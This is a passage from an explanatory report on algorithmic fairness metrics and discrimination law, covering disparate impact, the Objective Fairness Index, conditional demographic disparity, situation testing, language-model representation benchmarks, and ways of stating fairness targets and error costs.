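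The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers. The agency has listed rescinding it among its planned actions, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. In October 2026, the EEOC sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The proposal still appeared to be under review in early December, and it repeals nothing until the agency makes it final. The EEOC has moved faster on guidance that needs no such process. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the agency revoked its advice on using arrest and conviction records, which the Office of Legal Counsel had criticised.

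Title VII has not changed, and the Office's opinion lacks the force of law. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises employers that they can still face liability for disparate impact. A lawyer interviewed by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, called the opinion a significant shift in the federal government's position but not a change in the statute. Much of the doctrine developed through cases brought by civil rights groups and private individuals, who can still sue.

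States also have their own laws. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's adverse impact rules to automated decision systems in employment. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. The Office's reading of Title VII does not bind state agencies or courts, but its constitutional argument would threaten similar state laws if federal courts accepted it.

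### The argument over the doctrine

The government argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that could be liable for any such difference has an incentive to track its results by race and adjust its requirements accordingly. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this intentional discrimination against whoever loses out, even if the adjusted requirement looks neutral. Since the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so.

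On this view, employers cannot realistically rely on validation. The Office counts 34 essential items of documentation for showing that a test predicts performance at work, 19 for showing that its content matches the job, and 25 for showing that it measures a trait the job requires. It argues that employers who cannot afford this will prefer to adjust their hiring numbers. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that are likely to conceal an intent to discriminate. It reads Griggs as such a case, noting that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

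The critics reply that the doctrine protects people from requirements unrelated to the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that automated hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The question under Title VII is whether the algorithm measures what the job requires, just as it would be for a paper test. She adds that the doctrine protects qualified workers of all backgrounds. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the EEOC, has also objected to the end of disparate impact investigations while employers are adopting AI tools that may be biased.

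Part of this disagreement is about how employers behave. The Office supports its account mainly with court opinions and legal scholarship, not with data on how often employers adjust results by race. Raghavan and Kim give that account some support by describing developers who rebuild a model until it passes. But they also cite research showing that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their disparities, so pressure to reduce a disparity can sometimes lead an employer to a model that is just as good and excludes fewer people.

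The two sides also disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and evidence about employers cannot settle that. Suppose a classifier rejects many people from group B because of a pattern in its training data that neither the employer nor the developer noticed. Nobody may have done wrong if the wrong is treating people differently because of their race, but the employer has done wrong unintentionally if it is excluding people through a barrier that the job does not justify. The ruling in Griggs, which accepted the finding that the employer had not intended to discriminate, supports the second view. The Office replies that later Supreme Court decisions require a narrower reading.

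### The ratio without its legal source

The employer's impact ratio is 0.68 whatever happens to the Guidelines. An employer who adopted 0.8 only because federal agencies used it will need another reason if they stop, and the fact that 0.8 was a compromise between 70% and 90% is not one. For medical spending or mortgages, withdrawing the Guidelines changes nothing, since they never covered those areas. The EEOC still has to set priorities among cases. It receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026).

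Using the ratio as a goal may now carry a legal risk. Suppose an employer calculates the ratio, investigates, and finds that its classifier penalises people for living far from work. It removes that feature because distance has no bearing on the job. A second employer removes the same feature because doing so raises the ratio above 0.8. The resulting classifiers are identical, but on the Office's theory the second employer has discriminated intentionally if it acted to change the racial balance. The courts have not settled how far that theory reaches, though *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) already limits what employers may do to avoid a disparity. The Office accepts statistics as evidence of intent, so measuring a gap is compatible with its view even where designing a model to close the gap is not.

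The ratio also depends on records of who applied. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the Office declared the Guidelines unconstitutional, a White House office renewed approval for their record-keeping requirements until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, therefore advised federal contractors to keep asking applicants to identify their group. EEOC (2026) proposes to abolish a separate set of records, the annual workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the agency considers these reports unnecessary and burdensome and thinks they may encourage discrimination. The reports count employees, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them alone. If employers stop keeping applicant records once the Guidelines are gone, a rejected applicant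 may have no selection rates with which to begin a case.

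## Metrics built to follow discrimination law more closely

The impact ratio covers only the first step of a disparate-impact case. Some researchers have designed metrics that also include the second step, the employer's justification.

### The Objective Fairness Index

In *Facets of Disparate Impact*, Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024) start from *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court rejected requirements that had little to do with the job. They draw on it and later cases for a principle they call objective testing, which holds that a correct result from a rational, job-related test is not discriminatory. Their Objective Fairness Index compares what each group received with what it should have received according to the labels.

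A group's benefit is its selection rate, (TP + FP)/n. Its expected benefit is its base rate, (TP + FN)/n. Subtracting the second from the first removes the true positives and leaves the group's marginal benefit:

(TP + FP)/n − (TP + FN)/n = (FP − FN)/n

A positive figure means that the group received more favourable decisions than it had qualified members, and a negative figure means it received fewer. The index is one group's marginal benefit minus the other's. Rearranging the terms gives

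Index = (selection rate of B − selection rate of A) − (base rate of B − base rate of A)

The index is therefore zero when the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates. Briscoe and Gebremedhin say explicitly what each group should receive and why. For yes-or-no decisions, their target is the same as Eva's base rate tracking, whose rationale is philosophical rather than legal.

They argue that the principle has wide legal support, citing a European Commission report as evidence that 34 of 35 countries have such laws. But the cited part of the report concerns genuine occupational requirements. These exceptions let an employer insist on a protected characteristic when the job requires it, which is different from a rule that job-related tests are lawful. The American cases give the index a firmer basis.

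### Ricci and the discarded exam

The most important of those cases for the index is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of its promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done better than black and Hispanic candidates. Firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour, holding that an employer may not discard a test because of its racial results unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

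After the city discarded the exam, nobody was promoted. Statistical parity held because the groups had equal promotion rates, yet the Court found discrimination. Briscoe and Gebremedhin built small scenarios to show that their index handles such a case better than the impact ratio. In the table, the index is the smaller group's marginal benefit minus the larger group's, so a positive value means the smaller group is favoured.

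| Scenario | Smaller group | Larger group | Index | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam used | 1 of 6 promoted, 1 qualified | 8 of 18 promoted, 7 qualified | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Exam discarded | 0 of 6 promoted, 1 qualified | 0 of 18 promoted, 7 qualified | 0.22 | Undefined, treated as 1 |
| Exam discarded, but one more qualified person joins each group and is promoted | 1 of 7 promoted, 2 qualified | 1 of 19 promoted, 8 qualified | 0.23 | 2.71 |

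The impact ratio suggests serious bias when the city uses the exam and none when the city discards it. The index suggests the opposite, which agrees with the ruling. The index is also more stable. One extra promotion in each group moves the ratio from 1 to 2.71 but barely changes the index.

But the match with *Ricci* depends on the numbers chosen. If two of the six people in the smaller group and six of the 18 in the larger group had been qualified, discarding the exam would have given both groups a marginal benefit of −1/3. The index would then be zero, even though the city would have done what the Court condemned, for the same reason. In the original scenario, the index would still be 0.22 if the city had discarded the exam because someone leaked the answers. *Ricci* was about the city's reason for its decision, which a confusion matrix doesn't record.

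### Two datasets and a threshold

Briscoe and Gebremedhin also applied the index to COMPAS, treating a prediction that someone will not reoffend as the benefit. Both the index and the impact ratio indicated that the score was biased against some racial groups. They consider this important because defenders of COMPAS can attribute unequal predictions to unequal reoffending. The index accounts for differences in recorded reoffending, so a gap that remains is a problem even if the records are correct. This argument is useful against someone who trusts the labels, but an index of zero would not show that the score was fair if the labels were wrong.

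Their second test used 393,236 census records from Georgia to predict whether people were employed. With a random forest model, the two metrics largely agreed. With a naive Bayes model, the impact ratio favoured Pacific Islanders in seven of eight comparisons with other racial groups, but the index favoured them in only two. The naive Bayes model predicted employment for Pacific Islanders at a high rate, but that rate was still low relative to how many of them actually had jobs. This shows how much the target matters, although the predictions are hard to call a "benefit" because nobody in the census gained or lost anything from them.

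Briscoe and Gebremedhin propose that the index is large enough to matter when it exceeds 0.3 in either direction, and say that this limit should be lower where one expects good predictions. Both of the main *Ricci* scenarios fall within the 0.3 limit, so an auditor who applied it would find no bias in the decision that the Court held unlawful.

The limit has no legal source either. Briscoe and Gebremedhin say it comes from the standard deviation of the index over all possible confusion matrices. The derivation in their appendix gives 0.316, but this is the standard deviation of one group's marginal benefit. The standard deviation of the difference between two independent groups would be √2 times as large, or about 0.45. Even 0.3 is very permissive. If 60% of each group were qualified, an employer could select 60% of one group and 31% of the other and stay within the limit.

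### Testing the index on the applicants

In the hiring example, group A's marginal benefit is (8 − 12)/100, or −0.04, and group B's is (14 − 6)/100, or +0.08. The index is 0.12 in favour of group B, even though group B's selection rate is 18 percentage points lower. The employer would have to interview 12 fewer people from group B to bring the index to zero without changing any decisions about group A.

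The verdict reverses if recruiters mislabelled 20 qualified applicants from group B, as in the earlier example. Group B then has 10 false positives and 22 false negatives, so its marginal benefit is −0.12 and the index is 0.08 in favour of group A. The employer would have to interview eight more people from group B. Each qualified applicant whom the recruiters mislabelled lowers group B's marginal benefit by 0.01, whether or not the classifier selected that person, so thirteen such mistakes are enough to reverse the verdict.

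The index can also miss a bad selection method even when every label is correct. Suppose half of each group is qualified. The employer makes perfect decisions about group A and flips a coin for each of the 100 applicants in group B, which puts 25 people in each cell of group B's confusion matrix. Both groups have a marginal benefit of zero, so the index is zero, even though a coin flip has nothing to do with the job and half of group B's qualified applicants are rejected. The employer could even reject all 50 qualified people in group B and interview the 50 unqualified ones without changing the index, because each false positive cancels a false negative.

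Some of these problems come from the law, but most come from turning it into a formula.

| Problem | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The index accepts a gap in qualifications even if past injustice caused it. | Mostly the law, which allows job-related requirements that fewer members of one group can meet |
| The index treats recorded labels as true qualifications. | The formula. In court, the employer has to defend its requirement as job-related. |
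| An undeserved interview cancels an undeserved rejection. | The formula. A rejected applicant has no less of a complaint because someone else got lucky. |
| The employer's reason for a decision makes no difference. | The formula. The reason was central to *Ricci*. |
| The index ignores alternatives that would work equally well with less impact. | The formula. The third step of a disparate-impact case is about such alternatives. |

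The index is most useful as a supplement to the impact ratio. If the ratio is low and the index is near zero, the selection gap roughly matches the recorded gap in qualifications, and an investigator should examine the labels and the causes of that gap. The coin flip shows that an index near zero doesn't rule out a fault in the algorithm, although Briscoe and Gebremedhin suggest that it does.

### European law and conditional demographic disparity

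European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows few exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has an objective justification. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) describes the proportionality test for such a justification. The organisation must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is necessary for it, and that no less harmful means would achieve it.

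The EU has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice considered a rule that gave workers compensation for dismissal only after two years of employment. 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in the workforce met the requirement, and the Court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference. But *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) warns against treating such figures as a threshold, because the Court rarely relies on statistics and doesn't use them consistently.

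In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that discrimination law is deliberately flexible. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what can justify it, and software developers should not make those decisions for them by fixing a threshold in code. But courts have usually relied on intuition to recognise discrimination, and intuition works poorly for an algorithm that combines hundreds of features. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic that courts could interpret.

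The statistic compares a protected group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected. Among people who share some attributes R, such as the same qualification,

A_R = accepted members of the protected group / everyone accepted

D_R = rejected members of the protected group / everyone rejected

There is a disparity if D_R is greater than A_R. Without any conditions, group B makes up 38 of the 94 people accepted in the hiring example (40%) and 62 of the 106 rejected (58%), so there is a disparity. When D_R and A_R are equal, the groups also have equal selection rates among people with attributes R, so the target is the same as in conditional statistical parity.

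Wachter and colleagues illustrate the effect of conditioning with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. In published data for six departments, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. However, women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Conditioning on department, with each department weighted by its number of applicants, changes women's shares to 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a small difference in their favour.

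The same calculation gives different results for the employer depending on the condition. Suppose half of each group has at least five years' experience. Among these applicants, the classifier selects 40 of the 50 in group A and 30 of the 50 in group B. Among the less experienced, it selects 16 of the 50 in group A and 8 of the 50 in group B. The other rows use the licences and labels from earlier.

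| Condition | Group B's share of those accepted | Group B's share of those rejected | Disparity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 58% | Yes |
| Experience | 38% | 61% | Yes |
| Professional licence | 50% | 50% | No |
| Recorded label | 50% | 50% | No |

Each row describes the same decisions. An employer who chooses the third row assumes it may treat applicants differently based on whether they hold a licence, even though fewer people in group B hold one. That could be reasonable when hiring an electrician but not a receptionist. Interpreting the Berkeley figures requires a similar judgement, because someone could ask why the university offered fewer places in the subjects that women chose. Wachter and colleagues leave these choices to courts and regulators, and say that their statistic cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal.

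The proposal has two further weaknesses. First, the measured disparity depends on the groups' relative sizes. If ten times as many people from group A applied and each group's selection rate stayed the same, group B would make up 6% of those accepted and 12% of those rejected, so the difference between the shares would fall from 18 points to 6. Wachter and colleagues raise a similar objection to a test that some courts have used, which is whether the protected group makes up most of the people at a disadvantage. In their example, a company that disadvantages all 10 of its black employees would pass the test if it also disadvantaged 10 of its 100 white employees. Their own measure still detects the disparity in such cases, but a reader who judges by the difference between shares could underestimate it. Publishing the selection rates alongside the shares would solve this.

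Second, the measure rewards levelling down, so it can conflict with the way a court would correct discrimination even if it matches the way the court detects it. If the employer cuts nine interviews from group A, group B's share rises to 45% of those accepted and falls to 54% of those rejected, which halves the disparity without benefiting group B. The Court of Justice rejected this kind of remedy in *Cresco*, which concerned a religious holiday that only some workers received. It ruled that the employer could not restore equality by withdrawing the benefit and had to extend it to the others.

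### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a later article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, sorts metrics by whether a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every label exactly, would always satisfy them. Metrics that pass this test are called bias-preserving, because a classifier can satisfy them while reproducing any inequality in the labels, and the rest are called bias-transforming. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are bias-preserving, while statistical parity is bias-transforming because a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ between groups.

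They applied this test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review. Eleven were bias-preserving, and two more were bias-preserving if the classifier could predict perfectly without using the protected characteristic. The Objective Fairness Index would also count as bias-preserving, because an error-free classifier gives every group a marginal benefit of zero.

Wachter and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in Europe because EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that keep groups unequal as well as stopping new discrimination. Their example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It was designed to adjust pupils' grades to match their schools' past results, so strong pupils at historically weak schools received lower grades than they deserved.

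They recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people, and warn that bias-preserving metrics may create legal risk. If past hiring was discriminatory and a new model reproduces the pattern, a rejected applicant may have enough evidence to make the employer justify the disparity. Reporting equal error rates would not be a sufficient answer, since the labels used to count the errors would come from the same discriminatory decisions.

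The classification is a good reason to examine the labels, but it doesn't show whether they are biased. If the label records whether a patient has cancer and doctors diagnose every group equally well, equal true positive rates don't preserve anything objectionable. Bias-transforming metrics can also do harm. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing statistical parity in lending could lead people to take on loans they cannot repay, and so deepen the inequality it was meant to reduce.

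Whether a metric preserves or transforms bias can also depend on what it conditions on. Conditional statistical parity is classed as bias-transforming, but if the condition is the recorded label, it becomes equalized odds, which is bias-preserving. An employer that conditions on past appraisals instead may preserve nearly all the bias in the label while reporting a bias-transforming metric. The choice of condition therefore needs as much scrutiny as the choice of metric.

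How consistently EU law pursues substantive equality is also debatable. Weerts and colleagues find support for that aim in *YS v NK*, a case about cuts to large pensions that affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, did not regard this as a particular disadvantage for men, because it reflected men's already higher earnings. On that reasoning, the same gap may be acceptable when it falls on an advantaged group but not when it deepens an existing inequality. A metric that measures only the gap's size gives the same result in both cases. However, Weerts and colleagues also note that critics accuse the Court of following this approach inconsistently.

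### Situation testing with nearest neighbours

Courts often hear from one person who wants to know whether someone similar from another group would have got a better result. In situation testing, investigators can check this by sending out pairs of applicants who match in everything relevant except a protected characteristic. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) adapted this approach to existing records of decisions. Its method finds the people most similar to the complainant inside and outside the protected group, and compares how the two sets fared.

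Suppose a rejected applicant from group B complains. An analyst finds the k most similar applicants in each group and calculates

Δp = share rejected among the neighbours from B − share rejected among the neighbours from A

If the employer rejected 8 of the 10 neighbours from group B and 5 of the 10 from group A, the difference is 30 percentage points. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, calculate a lower confidence limit for the difference, which here is about −3 points at the usual 5% level. If the same rejection rates held among 30 neighbours from each group, the limit would be about 11 points, and the difference would be statistically significant. But the additional neighbours would be less similar to the complainant, which would make the comparison weaker.

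The definition of "similar" involves more value judgements. A simple distance gives every recorded attribute equal weight, so a difference in postcode could count as much as a difference in qualifications. In *From Laws to Algorithms*, Iritie and Lenders build on an algorithm that learns the weights from past decisions. It gives little or no weight to attributes related to the decision mainly through the protected characteristic, as postcode may be through ethnicity. They also avoid unsuitable comparisons by limiting how far away a neighbour can be, but this leaves the most unusual applicants, who have no close enough neighbours in the other group, without a score.

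Iritie and Lenders prefer their method to conditional demographic parity, partly because the latter relies on the law or experts to determine which attributes can justify a difference. But learning the weights from data doesn't remove that choice. If recruiters in both groups favoured graduates of a famous university, the algorithm would give the university a high weight, whether or not it was relevant to the job. The recruiters' habits would then help define who counts as similar.

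All such comparisons are open to the objection that a protected characteristic may have shaped the attributes that make people look similar. Alvarez and Ruggieri give the example of a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who have about the same salary and balance. But if being a woman has lowered her pay, those men may have faced fewer obstacles in reaching the same position. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead use a causal model to estimate what her finances would have been if she were a man, which gives a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare women like her with men who have about those amounts.

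In their experiments, this method found more possible discrimination than ordinary situation testing. This is expected because the men in the comparison are now better off, and it doesn't show that the extra cases are unlawful. The bank could reply that a lower salary makes a loan harder to repay, whatever caused it. Whether the bank should bear the cost of unequal pay is a moral and legal question, and correcting for the whole effect of gender on salary, as the causal model does, assumes that it should. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no such model is the only correct one, and they want stakeholders and experts to agree on the model. They also call their results evidence of potential discrimination, which someone would still have to argue in court.

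### Why base a metric on law

Even an imperfect legal metric has an advantage over one that a developer invents, because people disagree about what fairness requires, and legislatures and courts have the public authority to settle such disagreements. Wachter and colleagues argue that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to decide how much disparity is acceptable. A company that sets its own threshold also benefits from setting it low.

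Unlike a formula, the law also specifies who must present evidence first, when the other side has to justify itself, and how either side can appeal. A standard statistic fits well into these procedures. Rejected applicants often cannot afford to hire an expert. If every employer had to produce the same figures, applicants would have some statistical evidence without one, and neither side could pick the metric that suited its case.

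This is a strong argument for using a legal metric as evidence, but a weaker one for treating its result as a verdict. A court's authority applies to the ruling it makes after hearing both sides, not to a formula that researchers derive from that ruling. Weerts and colleagues add that the law, like the metrics, often leaves open what should be equal and for whom. Someone who turns to the law for a target may therefore still have to choose one themselves.

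### A checklist of inherited limits

A metric based on law also takes on the law's limits. Before relying on one, it helps to ask:

- **Which characteristics does the law protect?** EU employment law covers race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, the main directives cover only race or ethnic origin and sex, and none of them covers income. In *Parris*, the Court of Justice also declined to recognise discrimination based on age and sexual orientation combined where neither could be proved separately. Alvarez and Ruggieri found that testing each characteristic separately does miss cases at the intersection.
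- **Who is in the comparison group?** When an employer bans visible religious clothing, comparing religious with non-religious staff may hide the harm, because many religious people wear none. Comparing people whose religion requires such clothing with everyone else reveals it.
- **Which justifications does the metric accept?** The Objective Fairness Index accepts any difference in the recorded label, and conditional demographic disparity accepts any difference in the chosen condition. A court might reject either. It might also accept a model's accuracy as a justification, although accuracy on biased labels is poor evidence that the model works.
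- **Which jurisdiction does it come from?** In the US, a claim of disparate treatment requires intent, but direct discrimination in the EU does not. EU directives also set minimum standards, so a member state may have stricter rules.
- **Has the law changed since?** *Ricci* came 38 years after *Griggs* and changed what an employer could safely do about a disparity, and the federal government withdrew much of its support for disparate impact in 2025 and 2026. A metric needs a date and someone responsible for reviewing it.
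- **May the organisation correct the gap it finds?** Using a lower cut-off for group B could count as unlawful discrimination against group A. In the US, *Ricci* limits race-conscious changes to a test. In the EU, the Court of Justice has accepted flexible quotas but not automatic ones, and the law permits such measures without requiring them. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, note that some people describe fairness interventions in general as "algorithmic positive action", which would bring them under the same strict case law. An employer may therefore have a duty to investigate a gap but no right to close it by the most direct method.

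## Writing the target down and deciding who sets it

Some AI outputs have no recorded label to check against, and no law specifies how they should turn out. When someone asks a language model to invent "a CEO in the United States", there are no real applicants, so no individual character can be the wrong choice. The six models that Zheng and colleagues tested made 77–100% of these characters women. Possible targets for that share include 33.0% (actual chief executives), 49.8% (residents) and 50% (an equal split).

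These models produced too many women by all three standards. But a model that produced 40% women would have too many compared with actual chief executives and too few compared with residents. An evaluator who had not chosen a target beforehand could report either result. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem.

### Four commitments and two further premises

Zheng and colleagues break the choice of a target into four questions and give their own answers:

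1. What is being distributed, and for what use? They consider the chance of appearing in a role, in ordinary writing about the present-day world. No single character can be an error, so only the overall pattern counts.
2. Whose representation counts? They choose the residents of the country named in the prompt.
3. How should shares be allocated? Every resident counts equally, so each group's target is its share of the population.
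4. How are the shares measured? They use official statistics and surveys, with fixed rules for matching words in the text to categories.

An evaluator can agree that residents are the people who count and still give each category an equal share. If 90% of a country's residents follow one religion and 10% another, each member of the minority then counts nine times as much as a member of the majority. If the statistics office starts recording the minority as two denominations, the minority's combined target rises from 50% to 67%, even though no one's religion has changed.

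The four answers produce a target, but calling a model unfair because its outputs differ from that target requires two more premises. The first is that a model becomes less fair as its outputs move away from the best-justified target. Someone who only wants every group to appear sometimes would reject this. The second is that the measured gap is close to the one an evaluator would find with unlimited outputs, perfect population data and the best-justified target. Generating more text can reduce the error from limited outputs, but not errors in the population data or the choice of target.

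### What changes when only the comparator changes

Zheng and colleagues applied their procedure in a benchmark called AP-Bench. Six models each completed 8,640 tasks, with 30 samples for each combination of 12 places, six roles, two output formats and two prompt styles, for a total of 51,840 outputs. One prompt style left out demographic traits. The other told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but let the model choose them. The main results come from the second style because only gender could be compared across all six models with the first.

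They measured gaps with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For scale, a model that made every chief executive a woman would score 0.31 against the 49.8% target and 0.46 against the 33.0% target. The models' average scores across race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation were between 0.508 and 0.606 against the population-based targets. A model that matched those targets exactly would almost never score above 0.033 by chance, so these large gaps are not due to chance.

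Next, they replaced each population-based target with equal shares for every category and kept everything else the same. The score for an individual comparison, such as religion among characters in one role and country, changed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. The models' overall scores fell by only 0.041 to 0.070, because increases and decreases partly cancelled out. Only the two worst models swapped places in the ranking.

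The choice of target therefore matters little for finding which of these models comes closest overall, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a model represents a particular country acceptably. At the tolerances tested, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the comparisons switched between acceptable and unacceptable when the target changed.

### Residents or job-holders

Zheng and colleagues prefer residents to job-holders as the reference population because the make-up of a profession reflects education, promotion practices and discrimination as well as people's choices. Workforce statistics cannot show which of these influences are fair. Matching those statistics could still be right for a workforce simulation or a historical reconstruction, provided someone states that purpose.

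This is a good argument against using job-holders by default, but it doesn't show that residents are the right alternative. One difficulty is that a target based on residents is the same for every role, so applying it to "an imam in the United States" would make most imams Christian. The framework allows defensible exceptions, and an exception for imams is easy to defend, but it is harder to say whether midwives or soldiers should also be exceptions.

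Residents also include children, who cannot be chief executives. Where younger people are more ethnically diverse than older ones, a target based on working-age adults would be different. Zheng and colleagues reply that the target should depend on who belongs to the society in the story, not on who could do the job. But they adopt this as a premise, and list other groups that could matter for other uses, including citizens, the intended audience and the system's users.

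The purpose of a request is often unclear too. A business school that wants a case study about barriers to promotion probably needs realistic proportions, while a publisher of children's books may not. Readers might think the barriers have gone if half of all chief executives in stories are women, or see the present situation as natural if a third are. Evidence about how readers react would help, but population statistics don't include it.

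### A target statement for the two groups of applicants

The employer in the hiring example has labels and is subject to discrimination law, but it still has to answer the same kinds of question. It could do so in one paragraph:

> The employer treats an interview as equally valuable to every qualified applicant. Everyone who meets the published job requirements has an equal claim to one. The employer therefore aims to interview the same share of qualified applicants from groups A and B, and at least 75% in each. It will investigate any gap above 5 percentage points, and will not close a gap by interviewing fewer qualified people. Recruiters judge who is qualified without seeing the classifier's decisions. A second panel rechecks 20 people in each group whom the classifier rejected and the recruiters marked as unqualified. The personnel director and the elected staff council adopted this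 target on 1 December 2026 and will review it by 1 December 2027.

The classifier meets this target because it selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. A critic can now challenge each part of the statement separately.

| Part | What the employer has accepted | What a critic could say |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | An interview is worth the same to every qualified applicant. | It is worth less to people who lose a day's pay to attend. |
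| Claim condition | Only people who meet the published requirements have a claim. | The job does not need one of the requirements, and fewer people in group B meet it. |
| Pattern | Qualified people should have equal chances, with a minimum of 75%. | The employer could interview every unqualified person in group A and none in group B. |
| Tolerance | A gap of up to 5 points needs no investigation. | The employer gives no reason for choosing 5 points instead of 2. |
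| Label evidence | Rechecking 20 people per group is enough. | A few mistakes could change the result, and a sample of 20 could miss them. |
| Authority | The director and the staff council may decide. | Both represent people who already have jobs there, and no applicant had a say. |
| Date of review | The target can stand for a year. | The employer may change the job or the classifier sooner. |

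The objection about labels is easy to check. Suppose the recruiters wrongly marked three qualified people from group B as unqualified, and the classifier rejected all three. Group B's true positive rate would then be 24/33, or 73%, which is below the minimum and 7 points below group A's. The second panel would choose its 20 people from the 56 in group B whom the classifier rejected and the recruiters marked unqualified. It would miss all three mistakes about one time in four, so the critic can reasonably ask the panel to recheck all 56.

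The employer promises to investigate a large gap rather than automatically lower one group's cut-off, which may be unlawful. It could also explain why it chose 75% and 5 points. There are several ways to arrive at such figures.

### Stating the costs of errors

One way is to assign a cost to each kind of mistake, much as Petersen and Novick recommended in 1976. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe a version that minimises the total cost of errors but limits the gap in false negative rates (FNR):

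Minimise the sum over groups of (α × FNR + β × FPR) × the group's share of the population,

while keeping the difference in FNR between any two groups no larger than τ.

Here α is the cost of a false negative, β is the cost of a false positive, and τ is the tolerance. The employer's current classifier has false negative and false positive rates of 20% in both groups, so its cost is 0.2α + 0.2β. Suppose a stricter classifier selects 60% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. Its cost is 0.4α + 0.1β, which is lower if β is more than twice α. Both classifiers satisfy equalized odds, so the choice between them depends on α and β.

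Stating how bad each kind of error is gives critics a specific judgement to dispute. In cancer screening, Wu and colleagues consider a missed case more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, because further tests can correct a false alarm. They find the two errors much harder to weigh in criminal justice, where failing to prosecute may endanger a community and prosecuting too many people may stigmatise it.

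Weights are easy to attach to the wrong error. In their credit example, Wu and colleagues argue that refusing a deserving borrower does more harm than lending to someone who defaults. If approval is the positive decision, the refusal is a false negative, so α, the weight on false negatives, should be larger than β, the weight on false positives. But they set α at less than a tenth of β. Their final formula also omits β, so an employer could minimise it by interviewing everyone. It would be safer to name each error in ordinary words, such as "rejecting a qualified applicant".

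Wu and colleagues also point out that designers may know in advance which group the tolerance will disadvantage. If the best-performing classifier favours group A, a tolerance of 5 points will usually let group A keep a 5-point advantage. Group B can then expect to be worse off every time, even though the rule's wording treats the groups alike.

### Choosing a point on a frontier

A single number for the harm of each error also doesn't show who is harmed. When an employer rejects a qualified applicant, the employer loses a possible recruit and the applicant loses a possible job. Wilms and Heitz keep these losses separate by assigning one set of values to the decision-maker and another to the people affected. They then compare all possible decision rules on two scales, how well each serves the decision-maker and how fair it is by a chosen score. A rule is on the Pareto frontier if no other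 rule does better on one scale without doing worse on the other.

The frontier's position depends on the two sets of values, the fairness score, and how the chances of success are distributed within each group, not on how anyone builds the software. An auditor who can estimate those distributions can therefore tell how far an existing system falls short of the best possible one. If the employer's classifier falls short, a better rule could narrow the gap without making the employer worse off, so there is little reason not to look for one.

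On the frontier, the gap can be reduced only by giving up something else. Suppose that reducing the gap in selection rates from 18 points to 10 would mean interviewing two fewer qualified people, and closing it completely would mean interviewing nine fewer. These figures would inform the decision, but somebody would still have to judge whether equal selection rates are worth interviewing nine fewer qualified people.

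Choosing a point from the chart without looking at the rule behind it can also be risky. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which the decision-maker gains 1 from each success and loses 0.5 from each failure, so it does best by accepting everyone with at least a 33% chance of success. When the fairness score compares selection rates, every rule on the frontier accepts the people with the highest chances in each group. Wilms and Heitz then change the benefit to +1 for people who succeed and −1 for people who do not, as with a treatment that has severe side effects. Most rules on the frontier now accept the people with the lowest chances in one of the groups. An organisation could pick such a rule because the gap looks small, and then be unable to defend it to the people it affects.

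Their method also handles only one fairness score at a time. It cannot draw a frontier for equalized odds, which compares two rates.

### Asking the people affected

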